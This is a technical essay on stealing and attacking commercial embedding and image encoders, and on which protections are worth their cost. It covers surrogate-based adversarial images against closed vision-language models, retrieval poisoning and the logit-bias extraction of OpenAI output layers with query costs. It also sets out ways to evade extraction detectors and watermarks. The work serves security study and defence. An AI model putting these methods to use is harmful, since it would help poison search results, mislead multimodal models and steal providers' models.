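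*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) also attacked open encoders and paid ones from OpenAI and Voyage AI. It planted one passage per query, which usually reached the top five results. Larger, newer and paid encoders were no more resistant. The attack was harder when the planted passage had to compete with many relevant documents in the collection.

This attack queries the encoder up to 150,000 times per passage. If each text has 100 tokens, that is 15 million tokens, or about $2 at the price of OpenAI's larger encoder. A copy that costs $286 to make would pay for itself only after about 150 passages, even if it worked perfectly. Stealing the encoder therefore saves money only for an attacker who plans to poison search results on a large scale.

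Secrecy could matter more, as it does in embedding inversion, because a provider could notice an attacker submitting 150,000 variations on one suspicious text. An open surrogate hides the preparation even better than a stolen copy, since the attacker doesn't have to contact the provider. The stolen copy is the best choice only if the attacker needs secrecy and open surrogates don't work well enough.

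### What nobody has measured

A researcher could test the premise directly by preparing the same attack on a stolen copy of a paid encoder, on the best open encoder and on a group of open encoders, then counting how often each set of passages fooled the paid encoder. None of the studies described here does this.

Tamber and colleagues mention building adversarial inputs as a use for a stolen encoder, but they measured only how well their copies search. Wu and colleagues call a faithful copy of an image encoder a stepping stone to adversarial examples, but tested only how well their copies classify pictures. Liu and colleagues' attacker aims to keep the encoder's usefulness and send few queries, but not to build adversarial inputs that also work on the original encoder.

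*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) gives some support to the view that fidelity matters. It notes that attacks on hidden search models typically begin by training a surrogate to imitate the target, and warns that a weak surrogate can make the target look much harder to attack than it is. But the paper avoids this problem by not training surrogates in its own experiments, so it doesn't measure the effect.

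A copy would probably work better than a single unrelated open encoder, at least for passages that exploit an encoder's peculiarities, because such passages rarely fool the paid encoder when they are built on an unrelated one. Its advantage over a group of good open encoders is much less certain, especially for fluent passages. If the copy makes errors of its own, the attacker could even end up with passages that fool only the copy. Attackers could test finished passages on the paid service for a fraction of a cent, whether they used a copy or open encoders to build them.

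### Pictures and closed vision-language models

Attacks built on open surrogates seem to transfer better for images than for text. Changing a word usually changes the meaning, and the gradient only roughly estimates the effect. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can change all of them slightly and follow the gradient closely. Zhong and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on image search depend on this and can't be applied directly to text.

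Suppose an attacker wants a model to treat picture *x* as if it were picture *y*. With *K* surrogate encoders, the usual aim is to find a small change *δ* that makes their vectors for the two pictures as similar as possible:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\bigl(s_k(x+\delta),s_k(y)\bigr)$$

The limit *ε* on the change to each pixel keeps the altered picture looking much like the original to a person.

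Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used the open encoders CLIP and BLIP as surrogates to make pictures that fooled vision-language models, which answer questions about images, into describing something the pictures didn't show. Their targets, such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, were open models that they attacked as if the models' internals were hidden. Both contain image encoders of the same general type as CLIP, so it isn't surprising that the pictures worked on them.

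In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a group of open CLIP-style encoders to alter pictures, and report success rates above 90 per cent against OpenAI's closed models GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. An attack counted as successful if the model's description of the altered picture was similar enough to its description of the picture it was meant to imitate, so the rate depends on how strict that comparison is. All three models are now old, and the result doesn't show that the same pictures would fool their successors.

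If open surrogates succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, even a perfect copy of the target's encoder could raise the success rate by less than ten percentage points. This strongly supports the repaired premise for the models that Li, Zhao and colleagues attacked. A copy could help more if a newer model resisted adversarial images built using CLIP-style encoders. But the attacker would have to make that copy without seeing the encoder's vectors, because a chat service returns only text.

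The premise has less support in text search, because passages that exploit an encoder's peculiarities rarely transfer from open surrogates. But an attacker can also query a paid encoder directly, without copying it. A copy is therefore most likely to be useful against a closed text encoder when the attacker wants to promote unrelated messages across whole topics and either needs hundreds of passages or can't risk the provider noticing.

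## The image encoders inside frontier multimodal models

Stealing a paid encoder does little harm if an equally good one is free to download. The image encoder inside a closed chat model such as GPT or Claude may have no public equal, but outsiders can't check because customers can't run it separately. Chat services return text rather than the encoder's vectors, and no published attack seems to have recovered an image encoder through one. Companies accused of copying frontier models have instead collected the models' answers, which are more useful to a competitor than image vectors would be. A copy of the encoder would mainly help someone make pictures that fool the closed model.

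### How a picture reaches the language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token, so a picture has to be converted into the same kind of vectors. Typically, an image encoder first cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and returns a set of vectors that describe them. A projection layer, often a single matrix, then converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses. The language model processes them together with the vectors for the user's words.

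*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for an open Google encoder. The model's image encoder has 167 million parameters and works on patches 16 pixels wide. By default, it returns up to 280 vectors of 768 numbers for each picture, and the projection layer shortens each vector to 512 numbers. The vectors then enter a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, adapted from Google's open Gemma 4 models. EmbeddingGemma 2 averages the transformer's output vectors and projects the result to a single embedding of 768 numbers, whereas a chat model would go on to write an answer.

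CLIP processes images and text in separate encoders and compares only their final vectors. Choi, Duerig and their colleagues at Google call this late fusion in the technical paper on Gemini Embedding 2, and note that it handles inputs that mix text and images poorly. In a shared transformer, by contrast, words and image patches can each affect how the model interprets the other.

Many developers take a pretrained image encoder and freeze its weights while they train the rest of the model. Others train everything together on text and images, so that the encoder adapts to the language model. A developer can also leave out the separate encoder and pass image patches through one simple layer into the transformer, which leaves no image encoder to steal.

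Schechter Vera and colleagues used MMEB-v2, a benchmark of 78 tasks with images, videos and documents, to test the effect of freezing the image encoder. With the encoder frozen, their model scored 44.4 on the image tasks and 48.2 overall. Training the same encoder along with the other parts raised the scores to 50.1 and 52.3. This kind of training fits the encoder to one transformer, so a thief who moved it to another model would probably have to train the two together again to get the full benefit.

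### What developers disclose

Developers of closed models say little about their image encoders. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) quote OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which withheld the model's architecture and size, and a similar statement by Google about PaLM 2. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) wrote that companies typically keep even the patch size and the rules for resizing images private.

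Google has published somewhat more about Gemini Embedding 2. Choi, Duerig and their colleagues explain that it started from Gemini's weights, averages the transformer's output vectors and projects the average to 3,072 numbers. They say that Gemini converts pictures into tokens but don't explain how. Google publishes the weights of its open models, so anyone can inspect the image encoder in EmbeddingGemma 2.

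This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether open image encoders match closed ones. A chat model's score on questions about pictures depends on both the encoder and the language model, and a strong language model can partly make up for a mediocre encoder. GPT or Claude might therefore beat an open model on such questions while using an image encoder no better than SigLIP 2.

### What a chat service reveals about the encoder

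Text answers can't determine the encoder's vectors, even in principle. Let *V*(*x*) be the encoder's vectors for picture *x*, and let *P* be the matrix in the projection layer. The language model receives only their product, and for any invertible matrix *A*,

$$P\,V(x)=(PA^{-1})\,(A\,V(x))$$

Replacing the encoder's output *V*(*x*) with *A V*(*x*), and the projection *P* with *PA*<sup>−1</sup>, would not change any of the model's answers about images. An attacker could therefore learn at most the product *PV*(*x*), and would have to infer it from text that the language model produces many layers later.

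The attacker can still learn some of the encoder's settings. Hu and colleagues found the patch size of several closed models by asking them to count the cells in a six-by-six grid of coloured squares. If each cell is exactly two or three patches wide, the edges between cells fall between patches, so no patch contains an edge and the model tends to miscount. Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped when the cells were 28, 42, 56, 70 or 84 pixels wide, all multiples of 14, which suggests that its patches are 14 pixels wide.

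GPT-4o showed no such pattern at first, presumably because it resizes every picture to a fixed width. Hu and colleagues therefore placed the grid in the corner of a larger blank canvas. If the service shrinks or enlarges a canvas of width *L* to width *S* and then cuts it into patches of width *P*, accuracy should drop whenever the cell width is a multiple of

$$T=\frac{P\,L}{S}$$

On a canvas 448 pixels wide, accuracy dropped at multiples of 14, so the ratio of the encoder's input width *S* to its patch width *P* was 448/14, or 32. To find *S*, the researchers resized the pictures to several candidate widths before sending them and checked which width changed the answers least. It was 512 pixels, which implies patches 16 pixels wide.

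A small version of this experiment costs $10 to $50 per model. Hu and colleagues could compare their results with the published settings of open Qwen models, but they had no such check for GPT-4o or Claude. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are also old models now. Patch size is a single number in the encoder's design, and knowing it does not reveal any of the encoder's millions of weights.

### How Carlini and colleagues stole an output layer

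Some services return probabilities as well as text, and these reveal much more. Carlini and colleagues used them to recover the last layer of two OpenAI language models. In its final step, a language model multiplies an internal vector *v* by a matrix *W*, called the embedding projection matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score, or logit, for each token:

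$$z=Wv$$

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The length of *v*, the hidden width, is usually a few thousand, but the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so the scores can't all vary independently.

Suppose the hidden width is two and the vocabulary has three tokens, with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in *W*. If *v* is (*a*, *b*), the scores are (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*). Three prompts might give these results:

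| Prompt | Internal vector (hidden) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (0, 4, 4) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4) |

The scores for prompt 3 are half those for prompt 1 plus five eighths of those for prompt 2. The scores always lie in the same plane, however many prompts the attacker sends. The attacker sees only the last column of the table but can infer from it that the hidden width is two.

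With a real model, the attacker collects more score vectors than the hidden width and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors make them all look slightly independent, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, as in the alignment method, and looked for a sharp drop in the singular values. For an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th value.

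The same calculation gives the matrix. If the score vectors form the columns of *Q* and the internal vectors the columns of *H*, then

$$Q=WH=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad U\Sigma=WG$$

for some unknown square matrix *G*. In the small example, the attacker knows the plane but not which two directions in it the model uses as axes. More queries can't settle this, because a model with the matrix *WG* and internal vectors *G*<sup>−1</sup>*v* would return identical scores. Researchers call such a freedom a symmetry. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains a refinement that leaves less unknown. A model's last normalisation step places its internal vectors on a sphere, so the scores lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Fitting this shape reduces *G* to a rotation or reflection.

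OpenAI's service didn't return all the scores. It gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the visible five alongside the token *r* that was already most likely. If *y* is a returned logarithm, then for each of the four tokens *i*,

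$$z_i-z_r=y_i-y_r-B$$

For example, if the bias is 10 and the service returns −0.02 for the chosen token and −4.02 for the top one, the chosen token's original score was 6 below the top one's. Repeating this for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 12,500 queries per prompt, and the attacker needs more than a thousand prompts. But the queries are very short, so the total cost was low:

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
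|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues chose not to extract the last three matrices, to protect the weights. The well-known estimate that extracting GPT-3.5-turbo's matrix would cost under $2,000 applies only to the cheaper of the two versions they studied. OpenAI confirmed all five widths were correct. After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block it or make it more expensive.

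The attack recovered an output layer, which turns a language model's internal vectors into scores for words. An image encoder is at the opposite end of a multimodal model, with the rest of the language model in between. Knowing the length of the language model's internal vectors doesn't even reveal the length of the encoder's. In EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, the transformer's vectors have 512 numbers and the image encoder's have 768.

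The method also depends on the last step being a plain multiplication. The layers before it are nonlinear, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for reaching them. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* covers one layer deeper, but its method detects a bottleneck there rather than recovering the layer's weights. It is conjecture that similar attacks might one day work backwards to the image encoder.

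### Multimodal embedding services return vectors

A customer of Gemini Embedding 2 can send a picture and receive 3,072 numbers describing it, so the service can be copied in the way that Liu and colleagues copied Clarifai's image encoder. Google has shown that this works when the provider does it. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 to match vectors from Gemini Embedding 2 for text, images, audio and video. They used the squared distance between the student's vector *u* and the teacher's vector *t*. When both have length 1,

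$$\|u-t\|^2=2-2\cos(u,t)$$

Reducing this distance is therefore the same as raising the cosine similarity, which Tamber and colleagues aimed to do when they copied OpenAI's and Cohere's encoders.

Google's version took far more data than the theft of a text encoder, with about 2.3 trillion tokens used in the two stages based mainly on imitation. Buying vectors for that many tokens would cost about $300,000 at the price of OpenAI's larger text encoder. The actual cost could be quite different, since Google charges its own prices and a thief could reuse vectors for repeated inputs. A rough copy would need much less data, but no outsider seems to have published an attempt to copy Gemini Embedding 2.

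Even with all this training, EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 5.3 points below its teacher on MTEB's code tasks and 8.5 points below it on the multilingual ones. EmbeddingGemma 2 is small, so a thief who trained a larger student might get closer to the teacher's scores.

EmbeddingGemma 2 also can't replace a stolen copy for someone who needs compatible vectors. In an experiment during its development, further imitation training left the model's MMEB-v2 score at 52.3, while training on matching and non-matching pairs raised it to 55.5. Google used the second method for the final stage, which gave the model its own vector space. Unlike Voyage AI's free nano model, it therefore can't search stored vectors from the paid service. A thief who wanted compatible vectors could stop after the imitation stage.

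Someone who copied the service would still not have a copy of the image encoder inside Gemini. The service returns one vector for the whole picture, after the transformer has processed and averaged everything. In EmbeddingGemma 2, the image encoder outputs up to 280 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 215,040 numbers in all, while the full model outputs 768 numbers. Many different image encoders could produce the same final vectors if the later layers differed too.

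An attacker may be able to learn a little more by using Carlini and colleagues' argument about dimensions. EmbeddingGemma 2's last step expands an averaged vector of 512 numbers to 768. If this step only multiplies by a matrix, the embeddings can span no more than 512 dimensions, and someone with only a few thousand embeddings could work out the inner width. The same method would reveal Gemini Embedding 2's inner width if that width were below 3,072. Otherwise, the embeddings would show only that it was at least 3,072.

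It is also unclear how much a copy of the service would reveal about Gemini's chat models. Gemini Embedding 2 started from Gemini's weights, so the two may still process images similarly. But Google trained the embedding model further, and if that training included the image encoder, as it did for EmbeddingGemma 2, the two models' image encoders are no longer identical.

### Stolen weights

An attacker who steals a model's weights from the company's computers gets an exact copy of the image encoder, without having to query the model or account for symmetries. The attacker can detach the encoder, run it on any picture and compute gradients. But the attacker also gets the language model, which took much more effort to build, so the encoder would be a small part of the company's loss.

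Weaker access to the company's machines can also reveal part of the design. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which someone recovered the sizes of all a language model's hidden layers by running programs on the same server. A competitor who learned only the layer sizes of an image encoder would know something about its design, but not how to reproduce its vectors.

Companies sometimes publish a component that they use in several models. The audio encoder in EmbeddingGemma 2 is bit-for-bit identical to the one in two of the Gemma 4 models, so anyone studying how those models process audio can work with the actual encoder. Outsiders could do the same with a closed model that used a published image encoder, but they would first have to find out that it did. We can only guess whether Gemini's image encoder resembles Gemma 4's.

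### Competitors have copied answers

The largest known copying campaigns collected text. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using its Claude models to train their own. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
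|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewordings |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to explain, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training material for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Only Moonshot's list includes vision, and there too Claude would have produced written answers about pictures.

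The reported scale has grown since then. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI described a wider pattern in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and claimed that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They say Moonshot used models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which generate pictures.

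The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentioned one distillation case involving its most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts behind the campaign to Moonshot.

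These accusations come from companies with a commercial interest and from the government of a rival country. China's commerce ministry denied them and accused US companies of distilling Chinese models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Moonshot has also denied building its models this way. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has independently published logs or training data to prove the latest claims, which concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry depends on distillation. The evidence for large campaigns seems fairly strong, since several companies and agencies report similar ones, but how much the accused models benefited from them is much less certain.

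The campaigns took answers through chat services, which don't offer image vectors, so they don't show whether competitors value image encoders. But answers are probably more useful to a competitor than image vectors. A worked solution to a programming problem shows a student model what to do at each step, and the student can learn from it whatever its design. An image vector describes what is in a picture, which open encoders already do well. Even a competitor who wants better vision can train on Claude's answers about pictures and keep its own image encoder.

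### Replaceable part or useful surrogate?

The image encoder seems to be a minor part of what someone would need to build a rival model. In EmbeddingGemma 2, a small model, it accounts for less than a quarter of the parameters, and its share of a frontier model would probably be much lower. Jina AI has already built a product around an open image encoder. The rival would also need to adapt a stolen encoder to its own language model, since training the parts together improves the result, and it could adapt a free one with the same effort.

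The encoder matters more to someone trying to fool the closed model. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) tested pictures altered to make multimodal models describe things that aren't there. Pictures prepared on one open model worked better on other models with the same type of image encoder. This suggests that a shared component helps an attacker study a model they can't inspect, although encoders of the same type can have different weights.

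Hu and colleagues used three open encoders to add small distortions to pictures, which then fooled GPT-4o 78.5 per cent of the time but Claude 3.7 only 13.5 per cent. Allowing for each model's patch size and resizing raised the rates to 86.5 and 18.5 per cent. A copy of GPT-4o's encoder could therefore add little to the attack, while a copy of Claude's could in theory add a great deal. But the attack may have failed on Claude because its language model is less affected by small distortions, in which case even a perfect copy of the image encoder alone wouldn't help much.

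An attacker can't make that copy through Claude's text answers. The best target is a company that sells both a chat model and image embeddings from closely related models, as Google does. Pictures that mislead Gemini Embedding 2 might also mislead Gemini, and an attacker could prepare them by using a copy or querying the embedding service. No one seems to have published a test of this.

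## Which protections are still worth their cost

The best protections keep sensitive vectors and model weights out of an attacker's reach, and they cost honest users almost nothing. Adding noise to the vectors that a service returns is poor value, because it can harm honest customers and a thief can undo much of it. The right protection also depends on what an attacker could gain, which differs in these four cases:

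| Case | Main harm to prevent | Protection worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| General text service with open equals | A rival resells a copy | Contract terms, and perhaps a watermark |
| Encoder tuned on private data | A competitor gets the effect of expert judgements | Showing users documents instead of vectors |
| Store of sensitive vectors | Someone reconstructs the texts | The same access rules and encryption as for the texts |
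| Image encoder in a frontier model | Someone uses a copy to prepare misleading pictures | Guarding the weights and withholding the vectors |

### Adding noise to the vectors

Returning vectors helps a thief much more than returning labels does. Dziedzic and colleagues compared the two on a small image encoder. On a test with everyday objects, a copy trained on the encoder's vectors reached 75.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.9 per cent for a copy trained on labels and 79.0 per cent for the original. On house numbers, the copy trained on vectors reached 69.6 per cent and the copy trained on labels 38.1 per cent. A provider could return only labels, but then customers who need vectors for search couldn't use the service.

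The provider could instead return slightly wrong vectors. Suppose the correct vector is *t*, the copy's is *s*, and the provider adds random noise *ε* that averages zero. A thief who trains the copy to minimise the squared distance then has an average loss of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s-(t+\varepsilon)\|^2=\|s-t\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

The noise term doesn't depend on the copy, so with enough queries the thief ends up with the same copy as without noise. Dziedzic and colleagues tested noise on a thief who used this loss and on an honest customer who trained a classifier on the returned vectors. The table shows their accuracy in per cent:

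| Noise added to each number | Honest customer | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| None (two runs) | 67.1 and 66.7 | 66.3 |
| Average 0, standard deviation 1 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| Average 0, standard deviation 4 | 63.1 | 63.4 |
| Average 10, standard deviation 1 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| Average 10, standard deviation 4 | 62.2 | 55.8 |

Noise that averaged zero hurt the customer's results at least as much as the thief's. Noise that averaged 10 lowered the thief's score by about ten points, but a thief who noticed that every number was about 10 too high could subtract 10. Dziedzic and colleagues tested only a thief who didn't adapt to the defence.

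The noise could hurt customers who use the vectors for search more than it hurt the classifier. A thief averages out the noise over many vectors, but search depends on each document's own vector, so a small error can change which document ranks first.

*BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a thief can also repair altered vectors. The thief trains 128 small encoders on public pictures and applies likely defences to their vectors, which gives pairs of clean and altered vectors. The thief uses these pairs to train one set of networks to recognise each defence and another to reverse it, then cleans the target's vectors before training a copy on them.

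The repair worked against rounding, added noise and a defence that keeps only the largest numbers in each vector. When the target added noise, the repair raised the accuracy of a copy made with the StolenEncoder attack from 62.3 to 78.6 per cent on pictures of everyday objects. The largest gain, 24.63 points, was on handwritten digits when the target used both rounding and noise. Some gains on harder pictures were below five points. The repair also helped against defences it had not been trained on, though usually less. Training the repair network took four to nine hours, and a thief can reuse it on other targets. The targets were all small image encoders, so the results for a large text encoder could differ.

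*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) describes a more selective defence, which divides the vector space into regions and adds more noise as an account's queries reach more of them. This should affect thieves, who need vectors for all kinds of input, more than honest customers, who usually work on one task. The defence also transforms the vectors differently for each account, so that a thief can't simply combine the results from several accounts. The paper reports that honest customers lose no accuracy.

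That claim is plausible for a customer who classifies traffic signs, but less so for one who indexes an encyclopaedia. Ren and colleagues point out that abnormal queries are hard to define. A general text service has many customers with varied documents, and its lead over open encoders is at most a few points, so even a small loss of accuracy could drive away more customers than theft would. *Let Them Steal* (2026) similarly concludes that such defences for language models are difficult to deploy where quality matters.

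### Hiding the starting model

Tamber and colleagues advise providers to build on a model that outsiders can't guess, avoid revealing details such as the tokenizer, and be careful about publishing free vectors. This advice is untested as a defence, and the case for a hard-to-guess starting model rests on their suspicion that BERT made Cohere's encoder easier to copy.

Even if they are right about the cause, secrecy seems to protect only part of what a thief wants. When used alone, their copies of Cohere's and OpenAI's encoders lost almost the same amount of accuracy. The Cohere copy did much better than the OpenAI copy only when searching vectors stored by the original encoder. An unfamiliar starting model might therefore make it harder for customers to switch providers and keep their stored vectors, but do little to stop a rival from building a usable encoder.

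Secrecy also inconveniences customers, who use a published tokenizer to count tokens and split documents before sending them, and researchers, who benefit from free vectors. A provider that has already trained its encoder would have to start training again to change the base model. For a general text service, it makes sense to withhold unnecessary details about the next encoder, but not to retrain the current one.

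An organisation with a private encoder has less reason to disclose anything. However, it probably started from one of a few leading open encoders, and a thief could guess which one. Its vectors may also resemble the original model's closely enough to confirm the guess.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

A query limit strict enough to stop a thief would also block many ordinary customers, because making a rough copy takes far fewer texts than those customers need to index. Aligning an open encoder takes even fewer.

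Dziedzic and colleagues also considered making each customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, with harder puzzles for suspicious accounts. They concluded that setting the difficulty would be hard, since almost any query to a general encoder could be legitimate.

Monitoring causes honest customers less trouble if it raises few false alarms. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of 1,500 queries with earlier honest traffic. An open encoder turns the queries into vectors, and the detector measures how far the new batch *X* differs from an honest one *Y*. If *k̄* is the average similarity between queries, the measure is

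$$\text{MMD}^2(X,Y)=\bar{k}(X,X)+\bar{k}(Y,Y)-2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

If queries are as similar across the two batches as within each, the result is zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each batch but only 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2. The detector raises an alarm when the result is higher than 95 per cent of the results from comparing honest batches with each other.

In the tests, the detector flagged 0.3 per cent of honest batches and every batch that came entirely from a thief. It caught 93.7 per cent of batches in which a tenth of the queries were a thief's, but only 59.0 per cent when the share was a twentieth. A competing method caught 70.5 per cent of batches at that lower share, but also flagged 14.2 per cent of honest ones.

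Even a 0.3 per cent error rate can mean that most alarms are false. If a provider checks 10,000 batches and ten come from thieves, the detector will flag those ten and about 30 honest ones. A provider should therefore have someone review an alarm before blocking the account.

A thief can also choose less conspicuous queries. In one experiment, this lowered detection of the most diluted batches from 84 to 70 per cent, but the copy's accuracy fell from 76.4 to 67.4 per cent. The detector depends on clean records of past traffic. When Liu, Guo and Dong mixed 5 per cent of thieves' queries into those records, it flagged 63 per cent of honest batches.

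The detector was tested on collections of text queries, not on a live service or an embedding service. A general embedding service would be harder to protect because its customers differ so much. A law firm uploading its archive could look more unusual to the detector than a thief sending ordinary web passages.

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested a way to detect theft by looking for altered versions of the same picture. At one setting, their check missed 21 per cent of such pairs and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of other pairs. A thief can avoid the check by sending each picture only once, as the StolenEncoder attack does.

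Monitoring suits a private encoder better because the owner knows what normal use looks like. At a hospital, for example, web passages would stand out among searches of patient records, but the queries of an employee who copied the encoder using the hospital's own records would not. Keeping the vectors inside the search system is safer. Most staff need only the documents that a search finds, and the few developers who need vectors can have separate accounts with low limits.

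### Watermarks and contracts

A watermark can help a provider prove that someone copied its encoder, but it doesn't prevent the copying. The provider slightly changes some vectors in a secret way, and a copy trained on them learns the same change. In *From Essence to Defense*, Li and colleagues combine the original vector *e* with a secret signal *w* and scale the result to length 1:

$$e'=\frac{(1-u)\,e+u\,w}{\|(1-u)\,e+u\,w\|}$$

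Suppose *e* is (1, 0), *w* is (0, 1) and the weight *u* is 0.2. The customer receives (0.97, 0.24), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the correct vector. Its cosine with the secret signal rises from 0 to 0.24. To check a suspected copy, the provider sends it some texts that should carry the watermark and others that shouldn't. If the vectors for the first group are unusually close to the signal and those for the second group aren't, the suspect probably trained on the provider's vectors.

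Dziedzic and colleagues tested a different watermark. They trained an image encoder so that its vectors revealed roughly how far a picture had been rotated. Using a stolen copy's vectors, a small program could identify which of two ranges the rotation fell in about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent using an independent encoder's. Over many pictures, that difference was statistically significant. However, this method requires the provider to retrain its encoder.

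Thieves can try to remove watermarks. EmbMarker, an early method for text, marks only texts that contain certain words, and Li and colleagues describe an attack that removes its watermark while preserving the quality of the vectors. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method called WET to resist thieves who paraphrase texts to avoid the watermark. Li and colleagues object that WET, which transforms every vector, noticeably distorts them. They were promoting their own method, but their objection shows that a watermark can make the vectors worse for customers. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026), by Chen, Liang and colleagues, proposes another method, so researchers evidently don't consider the problem solved.

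The provider also needs the suspect's vectors to check for a watermark. It can get them from a rival that sells embeddings, but not from a company that uses a copied model only in its own search system. A watermark is therefore worth considering for providers of general text embeddings who are worried about resale, if it doesn't measurably harm search. It does little to protect a hospital against leaked records.

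Contract terms are cheaper and don't change the vectors. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to "engage in model extraction or stealing attacks" or to use outputs to develop competing AI models. But they allow customers to develop models that organise data, such as "embeddings or classifiers", as long as the customers don't distribute them. The terms clearly prohibit selling a copy of OpenAI's encoder. A customer who trains a copy for internal use might cite the exception, but the ban on extraction probably still applies.

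OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bans customers from building competing models, "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI also prohibits individual users from building competing models or trying to get around its query limits. These rules deter established companies that have something to lose in court. They are much weaker against someone using a false identity, and Anthropic's report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that people running large copying campaigns are willing to use false identities.

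Contract terms are still worth having for a general text service because they cost so little. A watermark could only provide evidence for enforcing them.

### Protecting stored vectors

A company that stores vectors of private texts should protect the vectors as carefully as the texts, since attackers can often reconstruct short texts from their vectors. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention rules suited to the original text. They didn't test these measures, but the reason for them is that vec2text can't reconstruct a text without its vector.

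Protecting stored vectors costs little if the company already has access and deletion rules for its documents. It can give the search program access to the vectors without letting every employee or contractor download them. When it deletes a document, it should also delete the document's vector, and rebuild the index if the vector is still in it.

Encryption protects a stolen disk or backup if the thief doesn't have the key. It helps less against someone who takes over the search program, because an ordinary program has to decrypt the vectors to compare them. Applying a secret rotation to the vectors instead would let the program search without decrypting them, since rotation leaves the cosines unchanged. But rotation is weaker than encryption because an attacker with enough vectors may be able to work it out, as Dar did for pairs of small open encoders.

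Limiting who can query a private encoder also helps, because vec2text reconstructs text by running each guess through the encoder. But an attacker with a stolen copy could get around this limit, so access to the vectors should still be strictly controlled.

Elaasar and Lopes suggest evaluating noise and shorter vectors as defences against reconstruction, but they tested neither. The geometry suggests that noise would be poor value. Suppose the owner adds random noise *ε* with standard deviation *σ* to each number in a stored vector, and the attacker is choosing between two guesses with vectors *a* and *b* of length 1. The noise changes the difference between their scores by (*a* − *b*) · *ε*, which has a standard deviation of

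$$\sigma\,\|a-b\|=\sigma\sqrt{2-2\cos(a,b)}$$

If the two guesses have a cosine of 0.99 with each other, the standard deviation of the error in the attacker's choice is 0.14*σ*. A legitimate user's search compares two documents that each have their own noise, so the standard deviation of its error is about 1.4*σ*. The noise would therefore disturb the search ten times as much as it disturbs the attacker's choice. It might still make an inversion model trained on clean vectors less accurate, but the attacker could train one on noisy vectors instead.

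### Options for a frontier model's image encoder

A company that keeps its flagship model's image encoder private can limit what its service returns, offer customers a different encoder and guard the weights. Chat services already return text instead of image vectors, which prevents direct extraction without making the service worse for people who want answers about pictures. Customers who want to search pictures need to get vectors elsewhere.

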